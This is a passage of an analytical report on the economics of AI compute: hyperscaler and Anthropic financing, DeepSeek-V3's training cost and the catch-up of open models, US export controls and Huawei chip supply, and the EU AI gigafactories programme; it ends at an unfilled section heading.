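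The gap could quickly become large. Suppose the five companies' cash flow and capital expenditure are both $800 billion in 2026. If capital expenditure then grows by 60%, as TrendForce expects for its nine companies, and cash flow by 23%, the companies would need about $300 billion from elsewhere in 2027, even before paying dividends or buying back shares. That is three times what Anthropic and its shareholders raised in the largest share sale in history.

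Companies can fill such a gap from their savings, by selling bonds or new shares, or by borrowing from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly instead of through a bank. Oracle has gone furthest, selling $20 billion of debt and shares in November alone. Its low cash flow makes it a poor guide to Microsoft or Alphabet, which can borrow much more before lenders worry.

Capital expenditure also understates what the industry has borrowed. AI XPV, a company that exists only to own racks, has $34.5 billion of debt, and Broadcom and Google pay nothing on their guarantees unless someone defaults, so neither the debt nor the guarantees appear as a cloud company's spending on chips.

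### Will lenders keep paying?

Epoch AI argues that a lack of money is unlikely to limit the growth of compute soon. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion programme of American data centres in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. Investors still lent nearly the whole sum, much of it before revenue rose sharply in 2026, and $4.5 billion of it without any guarantee from Broadcom. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $47 billion, so it can now support much larger loans. Each repaid loan should also make the next one cheaper. The share sale, three months after this analysis, supports that argument.

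This kind of financing is difficult to scale. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the AI XPV loan as the first of a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028, for OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At about the same price per gigawatt, that would take almost $700 billion, with guarantees of up to $580 billion. Broadcom projects AI chip revenue of $230 billion for its 2028 fiscal year, so it could hardly guarantee so much by itself. The guarantees would shrink as developers paid their rent, but other guarantors would still have to join or lenders would have to accept more direct risk. Lenders have so far accepted such risk on 13% of the AI XPV loan, at a much higher interest rate.

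Sceptics also object that suppliers are paying their own customers to buy from them. Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent it owes Broadcom. Nvidia invests in frontier developers and has guaranteed payments on OpenAI's 4.25-gigawatt Ohio campus. Nvidia expects sales of $40 billion per gigawatt from Vera Rubin, so the campus could bring it up to $170 billion. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Broadcom has had to follow Nvidia in using its balance sheet to support customers.

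Telecoms equipment makers, including Lucent and Nortel, did something similar in the late 1990s and suffered heavy losses when their customers went bankrupt. A supplier in this position can lose a customer, a loan and an investment at once. Its sales also become a poor measure of demand, because it has financed part of them.

The comparison is less alarming for two reasons. First, supplier money is a small part of the total. Broadcom's notes, Google's promised investment and the November share purchase total at most $108 billion, about 12% of Anthropic's commitments. Most of Anthropic's money comes from customers and outside investors, and more than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the past year. Second, chips sell for much more than they cost to make. At its present margin, Nvidia can lend a customer the full price of its equipment, recover less than half and still make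 a profit. Broadcom, whose margin on custom chips is nearer 50%, has less room for losses.

Fixed payments are a more serious risk than circular ones. The next table shows how long Anthropic's $249 billion would last if its revenue stopped growing, or if it fell immediately and stayed down. It assumes that Anthropic meets its commitments on schedule, keeps staff costs at $1.7 billion a quarter, has no other expenses and borrows nothing more.

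| Annual revenue | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | $10 billion | $56 billion | $56 billion left at the end of 2030 |
| $51 billion (down a quarter) | $27 billion | $73 billion | money runs out in late 2030 |
| $34 billion (down by half) | $44 billion | $90 billion | money runs out in early 2030 |

The test is a little favourable to Anthropic because it omits taxes, ordinary running costs and the $150–175 billion of payments outside the commitment total. It is unfavourable in another way, since about a quarter of the commitments have conditions or termination rights that Anthropic could use in a crisis. Even so, the share sale has given Anthropic enough money to survive for several years without growth. Before the sale, it had a little over half as much money and would have run out during 2029 even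 with revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Lenders to the wider industry have less protection than these figures suggest, because most of them depend on the same few developers. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co called the financing "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies". If OpenAI and Anthropic both disappointed, a landlord could not replace one with the other. Epoch AI's argument is about whether investors will keep lending, so it does not cover the risk that they lend freely for years and still lose money.

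People who think the industry is overinvesting disagree about how much would survive a crash. When the telecoms companies collapsed, they left behind fibre cables that others bought cheaply and used for decades. Chips lose most of their value within five years, so a similar collapse would leave less behind. Buildings, substations and grid connections last much longer but make up only about a third of a site's cost.

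## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, which was finished in 2022, would have cost about $80 million at rental prices. DeepSeek-V3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. When DeepSeek's next model, R1, became popular in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

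If a competitive model costs only $6 million to build, the expense will not keep many rivals out of the market. Whether it costs that little depends on what the $6 million paid for.

### What DeepSeek counted

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the H800 chip-hours used in each stage of the final training run. DeepSeek multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
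|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours. Developers now spend far more on post-training because it includes reinforcement learning.

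Outsiders can check the chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10^24 in the pretraining hours, which implies 35% utilisation. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chips are twice as fast. If it had done all the work that way, utilisation would be 17%. Both values are within the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu use for pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas, about 10% below DeepSeek's total. The $5.6 million is therefore credible as the price of the final run.

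### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. The fuller estimates below use different definitions of the cost.

| What the estimate covers | How to get it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 | $5.6 million |
| Final run and the experiments for this model | 1.2 to 4 times the final run, the range Cottier and colleagues used | $7–22 million |
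| A whole research programme | Final runs at 9.6–22.6% of research compute, as Denain and Wu found at three developers | $25–58 million |
| Buying the cluster | 2,048 chips at $30,000 each, with servers and network | $61 million |
| All the servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | about $1.6 billion |

Staff pay would add to any of the first three. For example, a team of 150 people at $200,000 each would cost $30 million a year, more than five times as much as the final training run.

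The SemiAnalysis figure is an outside estimate for about 50,000 GPUs. High-Flyer also used these GPUs for its own business, so only part of the figure should be counted towards DeepSeek's models. The middle rows apply other companies' ratios to DeepSeek and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even so, the research programme behind DeepSeek-V3 probably cost at least several times the headline figure. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in the same year.

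DeepSeek-V3 also trailed the best models of its time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each open model's release date with that of the first closed model to get the same score on an index of benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released 9.8 months earlier, the widest gap in the series. DeepSeek had shown only how cheaply a company could reproduce results that another had achieved months before.

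### Fixed costs and the number of sellers

In economists' terms, research and training are a fixed cost and inference is a variable one, which grows with the number of users. If F is the fixed cost per year, N the number of users and c the yearly cost of serving one of them, then:

average cost per user = F / N + c

Suppose serving a user costs $60 a year and developing a leading model costs $1 billion a year.

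| Developer | Fixed cost | Users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | $1 billion | 100 million | $10 | $70 |
| Smaller rival with the same research | $1 billion | 10 million | $100 | $160 |
| Follower that learns from the leader | $100 million | 10 million | $10 | $70 |

At a price of $100, the leader makes a profit of $3 billion and the smaller rival loses $600 million. The rival needs more customers, but cutting its price to attract them would mean losing more on each one. It may run out of money before it grows, which is why industries with high fixed costs tend to end up with few sellers. The follower avoids this problem because its fixed cost, like its number of users, is a tenth of the leader's.

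Size is less of an advantage in AI than in ordinary software, because each answer takes chip time, whereas one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing. OpenAI's compute costs in 2025 were split evenly between research and inference. A developer with the same research budget and twice as many users would have a 25% lower compute cost per user. With half as many users, the cost per user would be 50% higher, and with a tenth as many it would be 5.5 times as high. Growth therefore saves a very small company a great deal per user, but the saving for a large one is limited, because the cost per user cannot fall below the cost of inference.

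High fixed costs also make price competition dangerous for every firm. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how two firms selling identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. In the example, that price is $60 a year, and neither firm recovers any of its research spending. Firms then have to leave the market, make their products different or persuade investors to cover the losses.

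### Korinek and Vipra on concentration

The economists Korinek and Vipra applied this reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Besides economies of scale, they found economies of scope, because one model can write code, edit text and deal with customers, which spreads a single development cost over many markets. Their two main worries about competition were that the market could tip, with one seller's lead helping it to extend that lead, and that developers could integrate vertically by combining with chipmakers or with companies that sell products built on their models. Google already develops models, designs chips, rents compute to Anthropic and owns shares in it.

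The paper's drafts show how quickly the market can change. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft, warned that the market for the most advanced models might become "extremely concentrated". In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

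The best models were also close together. OpenAI's leading model was 37 points ahead of Google's on the leaderboard, and the rating formula converts points into the chance of winning a vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

With a 37-point rating lead, OpenAI's model would win about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra noted that developers' prices barely covered their variable costs, which is close to what Bertrand's model of price competition predicts. They still expected economies of scale to favour market concentration later.

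The leaders' prices have not stayed at that level. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill, including research, came to 48% of its revenue, so customers were paying much more than it cost to serve them. Customers evidently pay extra for the newest models. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantial sellers of closed models in 2025 and a crowded field of open ones. It argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

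### How a follower saves money

A follower's fixed cost is lower partly because it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Denain and Wu describe several ways knowledge spreads, including publications, rumours and studying how a rival's model behaves. Sometimes just learning that something is possible lets a company concentrate on one approach instead of trying ten.

Better algorithms also reduce the cost, and DeepSeek published some of its own. The model's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using all of them would take 18 times as much arithmetic and, at the same price and utilisation, raise the cost of pretraining from $5.3 million to about $97 million. This comparison overstates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would probably be better. Rivals can copy the design from the published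 paper for free.

A follower can also use a technique called distillation, in which it sends a leader's model many prompts, records the replies and trains its own model to give similar ones. This replaces some of the expensive work of writing good examples or letting a model discover solutions by trial and error. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way, more than DeepSeek or the Chinese developer Moonshot.

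At Claude Opus 5.5's price of about $20 per million output tokens, 13 million exchanges of 2,000 output tokens each would cost about $520,000. That is 0.4% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. Answers ten times as long would still cost less than 4%.

A company that uses distillation still has to pay to pretrain a model large enough to learn from the other model's answers. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company relied on distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from Claude's writing on the web, and Denain and Wu give the evidence little weight.

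Leading labs can also try to slow rivals that are catching up. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller update built on an existing model. GLM-5.5 is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as that existing model.

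The remaining saving comes from renting, because a follower does not have to build a data centre. Anthropic reached the frontier almost entirely on rented compute. Small companies can rent part of the largest sites, and Epoch AI lists Cursor, which makes coding software, and the start-up Reflection among the users of Colossus 2. But rents have risen with the shortage of chips. In late November 2026 an Nvidia B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to an index quoted by The Business Times. A B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so an H100-equivalent costs about $2.90 an hour, 45% more than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed.

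### How far behind the followers are in 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he counted back from the day it could be downloaded to the first day a closed model on public sale scored at least as high. All the scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that he could apply to models from different years.

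| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

By this measure, the best open model falls one day further behind every day until a better open model replaces it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 and was 93 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

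Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, puts open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on new work. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with models they had not released.

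Even a lag of eight to ten months is short compared with the time it takes to build a data centre. It is also similar to the gap when DeepSeek-V3 was released, so by the most pessimistic of these measures, followers have roughly kept pace while the leaders' compute budgets have multiplied.

The order of the models shows that money and chips are not enough to catch up. Amazon designs its own chips and can buy almost any others it wants, yet its Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Moonshot has far less compute and was half as far behind.

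### Export controls as a cost

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers responded partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, where the restrictions on shipments did not apply. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks much of this renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on access to American technology (BIS 2026).

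Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains the rule's terms. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, and data centres that operate as one are counted together. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

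A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating, would total 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still train DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take it almost 17 years at the utilisation typical of pretraining.

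Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People who spoke to The Business Times said it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. On Raschka's measure, that would increase its average lag even if every new model came as close to the leaders as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. A model that starts two months behind and stays on sale for six months is five months behind on average. If it stays on sale for a year, the average is eight months. The forecast comes from anonymous sources, Chinese companies have reason to complain about the rule, and the American government may still grant licences.

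#### The price of Chinese chips

Chinese developers can use chips from Huawei, the country's leading designer of accelerators. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares what a company could install in a 400-megawatt data centre. The H200 in the last column is an older Nvidia GPU that the Trump administration agreed to let Chinese companies buy. Usable compute allows for the time chips spend waiting for memory. One petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

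| | United States, Nvidia GB200 | China, Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | China, Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems installed | 2,154 | 520 | 3,280 |
| Price of hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Usable compute, in petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per 1,000 petaflops | $39 million | $51 million | $72 million |

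Huawei's system uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 rack, so the site can hold far fewer of them. Cheaper construction makes up for some of this. Compute from Huawei's chips still costs a third more than compute from Nvidia's at ChinaTalk's price of $2.6 million for a GB200 rack, and about an eighth more at Bernstein's price of $3.4 million.

A well-funded company could afford a penalty of that size, but the comparison leaves out the software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software as unstable and poorly documented, and concludes that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

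#### The number of Chinese chips

Supply is the harder limit. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

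Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They used Epoch AI's usual satellite method, looking for moving fans and water vapour to decide which buildings were running, and inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. Their estimate was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which they treated as the largest site in the world. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has since grown to about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so the Horinger estimate is now about 5.5% of its capacity.

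Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. It estimates the cost so far at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, based on Epoch's standard cost per gigawatt rather than what Huawei paid.

Huawei's total sales point to a similar conclusion about the country as a whole, which one site may not represent. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 H100s, and 600,000 of the older 910B. If a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, the total is about 920,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Colossus 2 has alone. Chinese developers have more compute than this total suggests, because they also use Nvidia chips at home and abroad. The November rule therefore threatens a part of their supply that Huawei can't quickly replace.

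### Serving customers at scale

A company that catches up by training a good model still has to pay to run it. OpenAI spent roughly $8.5 billion on inference in 2025, half of its compute budget. A company with a hundredth of that usage and the same efficiency would spend about $85 million a year on inference, 15 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it did not have enough compute to meet demand (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, which would let other companies run it on their own chips and spread it much further than Moonshot's data centres allowed. Krywko suggests this makes practical sense for a company competing with richer rivals.

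Publishing a model's weights shifts the cost of inference to whoever runs it, and much of the revenue may go to them too. Several companies can offer the same model, so they compete mainly on price and speed, which is close to Bertrand's case of identical products. Korinek and Vipra point out that free distribution is best for society, because one person's use of a model doesn't leave less of it for others. But it doesn't pay for the next model. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, but a company whose only business is AI has no such income.

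Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens to use Kimi through its own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Open models therefore put the most pressure on the leading companies' older and smaller models, while a leader can still charge more for its best model.

### Reaching the frontier

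Building the world's best model costs much more than building one that follows it. Korinek and Vipra used xAI as evidence that a newcomer could still build a leading model. Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 was among the top three on the leaderboard. They concluded that the market was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

The amounts needed have since grown. If OpenAI spends half of its 2026 compute budget on research, that will be five times what it spent in 2024. A newcomer doesn't have to match all of this, because it can start by learning from the leaders. But to overtake them, it has to pay for experiments that nobody has done before. Meta's difficulties in 2025 show that even a company with plenty of chips can spend heavily and fall behind.

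Catching up also depends on whether there will be enough compute left for newcomers to rent. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply the leading developers used. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
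|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 11% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% | at least 8% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | about 4% | 5–6% |

Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute. If their AI laboratories used about half of that, they accounted for another 15% or so of the world total, which puts the five leading developers together at less than half. These numbers are rougher than most of Epoch AI's, and the estimate for the two laboratories is close to a guess.

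So at the end of 2025 a newcomer with enough money could compete for a large pool of compute outside the leading developers. That pool may shrink. Epoch AI considers a case where OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

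The leaders could not continue at that speed for much longer, because they would soon be using almost everything the chip industry produced. To keep quadrupling their compute after that, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' compute would grow more slowly, making it easier for others to keep up. But a newcomer would then have to win chips away from companies that had reserved them years in advance.

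## The European AI gigafactories and public money for computing

Governments and universities once owned most of the world's largest AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the computing performance in the sample rose from about 40% to 80%, and the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the leading private machines grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, a public machine that matches a private one at first has about half its performance two years later. The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing performance, and companies keep some sites secret, so the true public share may be smaller.

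The European Union wants to give its researchers and companies more computing power through AI gigafactories. Private consortia would build and run up to seven of these large data centres, with governments as guaranteed customers.

### The plan and its money

The European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a programme to attract investment in AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, the plan aimed to mobilise €20 billion for up to five sites. The Commission counts private money attracted by public money as "mobilised", so the EU never set aside €20 billion of its own. The plan has since grown to seven sites and about €30 billion. Roughly €10 billion of that would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for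 seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, runs the programme. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out two sizes of site and two phases:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in phase 1, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
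| Minimum chips in phase 2, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum IT power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Money from participating countries | at least as much as the EU | at least as much as the EU |

Only the phase 1 money is firm. The EU will provide €1 billion in total across all seven sites, and participating countries must add at least another €1 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which runs from 2028 to 2034.

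EuroHPC JU estimates that each site will cost at least €4–5 billion. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, which gives €4.0 billion for 120 megawatts and €5.0 billion for 150 (at $1.15 to the euro, the rate for all conversions below). But EuroHPC JU also wants bidders to install the latest chips. A site with Vera Rubin chips would cost an estimated $52 billion per gigawatt, which would bring the total for the seven sites to about €42 billion, €12 billion more than planned.

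### What governments would buy

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, adopted in January 2026, is the programme's legal basis. Open Future, a European digital policy organisation, says in its opinion article *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the regulation let governments either help pay for the computers or promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC JU chose the second option.

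The consortium raises the money, buys the machines and pays the running costs. Public payments begin once the site has passed a technical audit, no later than 18 months after the contract, and continue for five years. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing if the site is never finished, but the consortium has to finance construction without public money.

A guaranteed customer makes it easier to borrow, as Anthropic's leases did for the owners of its chips. For a large site, the guaranteed public money is €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. At 7% interest, that would repay a loan of about €330 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the full site. The loan would have to be smaller still because the operator must also pay for electricity and staff.

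EuroHPC JU also caps the EU's purchases at 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. If all seven consortia built the minimum phase 2 capacity, a combined 600,000 H100-equivalents, with Nvidia's GB300 racks, they would need about 3,300 racks at about 180 H100-equivalents each. At $5 million per rack, these would cost €14.5 billion, and the cap would limit the EU's contribution to about €2.5 billion, half of the advertised €5 billion. Storage and other eligible equipment would raise the limit somewhat. A large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment to receive its full €1 billion.

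Governments will mostly buy managed services, because many of the intended users cannot run a cluster themselves. At first, half of the public computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones will go to ready-made services such as hosted models, which suit small firms and public offices. The rest will go to development platforms for researchers and engineers, with direct access to the chips for experts. Bidders must offer fixed prices, and the price for a given amount of computing cannot rise in phase 2. This protects buyers less than it seems to, because that price normally falls every year.

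The consortium can sell the remaining computing time to customers anywhere in the world. Its lead member, the coordinator, must be under European control, and operating data must stay in the EU. A public board must approve changes of ownership and access for foreign customers that raise security concerns. But large American cloud companies may rent capacity and resell it under their own rules, exempt from most of the programme's conditions on European control.

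### The state of the programme in December 2026

No gigafactory exists yet. EuroHPC JU has not chosen any sites, and the operators have received no public money under the programme because payments start only when a site opens.

The timetable has slipped several times. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* gave February 2026 "or later" as the planned date for the call for tenders. The call opened on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Companies often submit large tenders in the last few days, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence that nobody was interested.

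Delays in national budgets were a more serious problem. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money, but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). It also discarded every draft and submitted bid for technical reasons, so consortia had to enter them again.

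The known candidates announced their plans before the deadline:

- In France, the AION consortium plans a site of one gigawatt, according to Dosi (2026), in *Gigafactory IA in Europa*. At Epoch AI's rate, that would cost about €33 billion, more than the whole programme.
- The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) describes a Portuguese bid for the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time and the same again from EuroHPC JU.
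- The French computer maker Bull and the Czech network operator ČRA have signed a memorandum on a Czech site, reports Boero (2026), in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA*.
- The ÆTHER consortium wants to use chips from the European companies Axelera and SiPearl, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026).

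Agence Europe reports that eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland, have signed the joint purchasing agreement. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts France's planned contribution at €100 million. That would match the EU's phase 1 funding for a medium site but only half its funding for a large one, although several countries can share the cost.

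EuroHPC JU expects to select the winners in early 2027 and the sites to open within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). On that schedule, the first machines would run in the second half of 2028. Medium sites will probably open later because they have an extension.

### How many gigawatts the money could buy

The table converts the programme's main sums into data centre capacity, using Epoch AI's standard rate and the higher estimate for Vera Rubin sites.

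| Sum | Capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt | Capacity at $52 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion (firm public money) | 0.06 GW | 0.04 GW |
| €10 billion (all public money) | 0.30 GW | 0.22 GW |
| €20 billion (the 2025 announcement) | 0.61 GW | 0.44 GW |
| €30 billion (public and private money) | 0.91 GW | 0.66 GW |

The table overstates what public money can buy, because governments will rent computing time at a price that includes the operator's costs and profit.

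If all seven sites reach their minimum power, they will have 930 megawatts of IT power in total, slightly less than Colossus 2 had in September 2026. Their combined minimum of 600,000 H100-equivalents is about 40% of what Colossus 2 has now. By mid-2028, when the first gigafactories might open, Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should have about 2.3 gigawatts.

The five largest cloud companies expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the €30 billion programme in about 16 days, and of the firmly committed public money in about one day. Their spending also covers warehouses and offices, but if only half went on AI, the programme would still equal about a month of their AI spending.

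### Computing for researchers and small firms

The programme's least ambitious aim is to give researchers, public bodies and small companies access to large computers. Governments could largely achieve this with the firmly committed public money, which would give them about €400 million a year to spend. At the November 2026 rental price of $2.90 per H100-hour, that would buy about 159 million chip-hours a year, or 18,000 H100s running constantly. Managed services cost more than bare chips, so the real number will be lower.

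That is still a lot of computing for users who have little of their own. A thousand research groups and small companies could each use 18 chips all year. In chip-hours, it would be enough for 57 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

The EU already offers such access on a smaller scale through its earlier AI Factories programme, a €2.6 billion investment in 19 sites attached to European supercomputers (EuroHPC JU). The sites give small firms and start-ups free support. The most powerful of these supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, which scientists share. The money firmly committed to the gigafactories would therefore add somewhat less than another JUPITER for public users, and the full €10 billion would add at most five times that amount.

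### A European frontier model

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) presents the next frontier models as a step towards AGI and argues that regions able to build them will lead in innovation and attract the best researchers.

One large gigafactory would have enough chips to train a strong model. At typical utilisation, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 47 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer operations than that. EuroHPC JU wants operators to give such a job a single undivided block of chips, though they only have to make their best effort.

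Leading the field would take far more. By the same arithmetic, a large site doing nothing else could complete about 8 × 10^26 operations a year, about half of Nesov's guess for the training run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. Renting the whole site for a year at $2.90 per chip-hour would cost about $2.5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI will spend on research compute in 2026 if it uses half its budget that way. The programme pays only for computing, so a developer would still need other money for researchers.

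These sums could support a European equivalent of DeepSeek, which would train good models several months after the leaders. A European developer could do this today on rented American chips if it could get them, so the case for gigafactories depends largely on whether European users can rely on foreign suppliers.

### The argument from national independence

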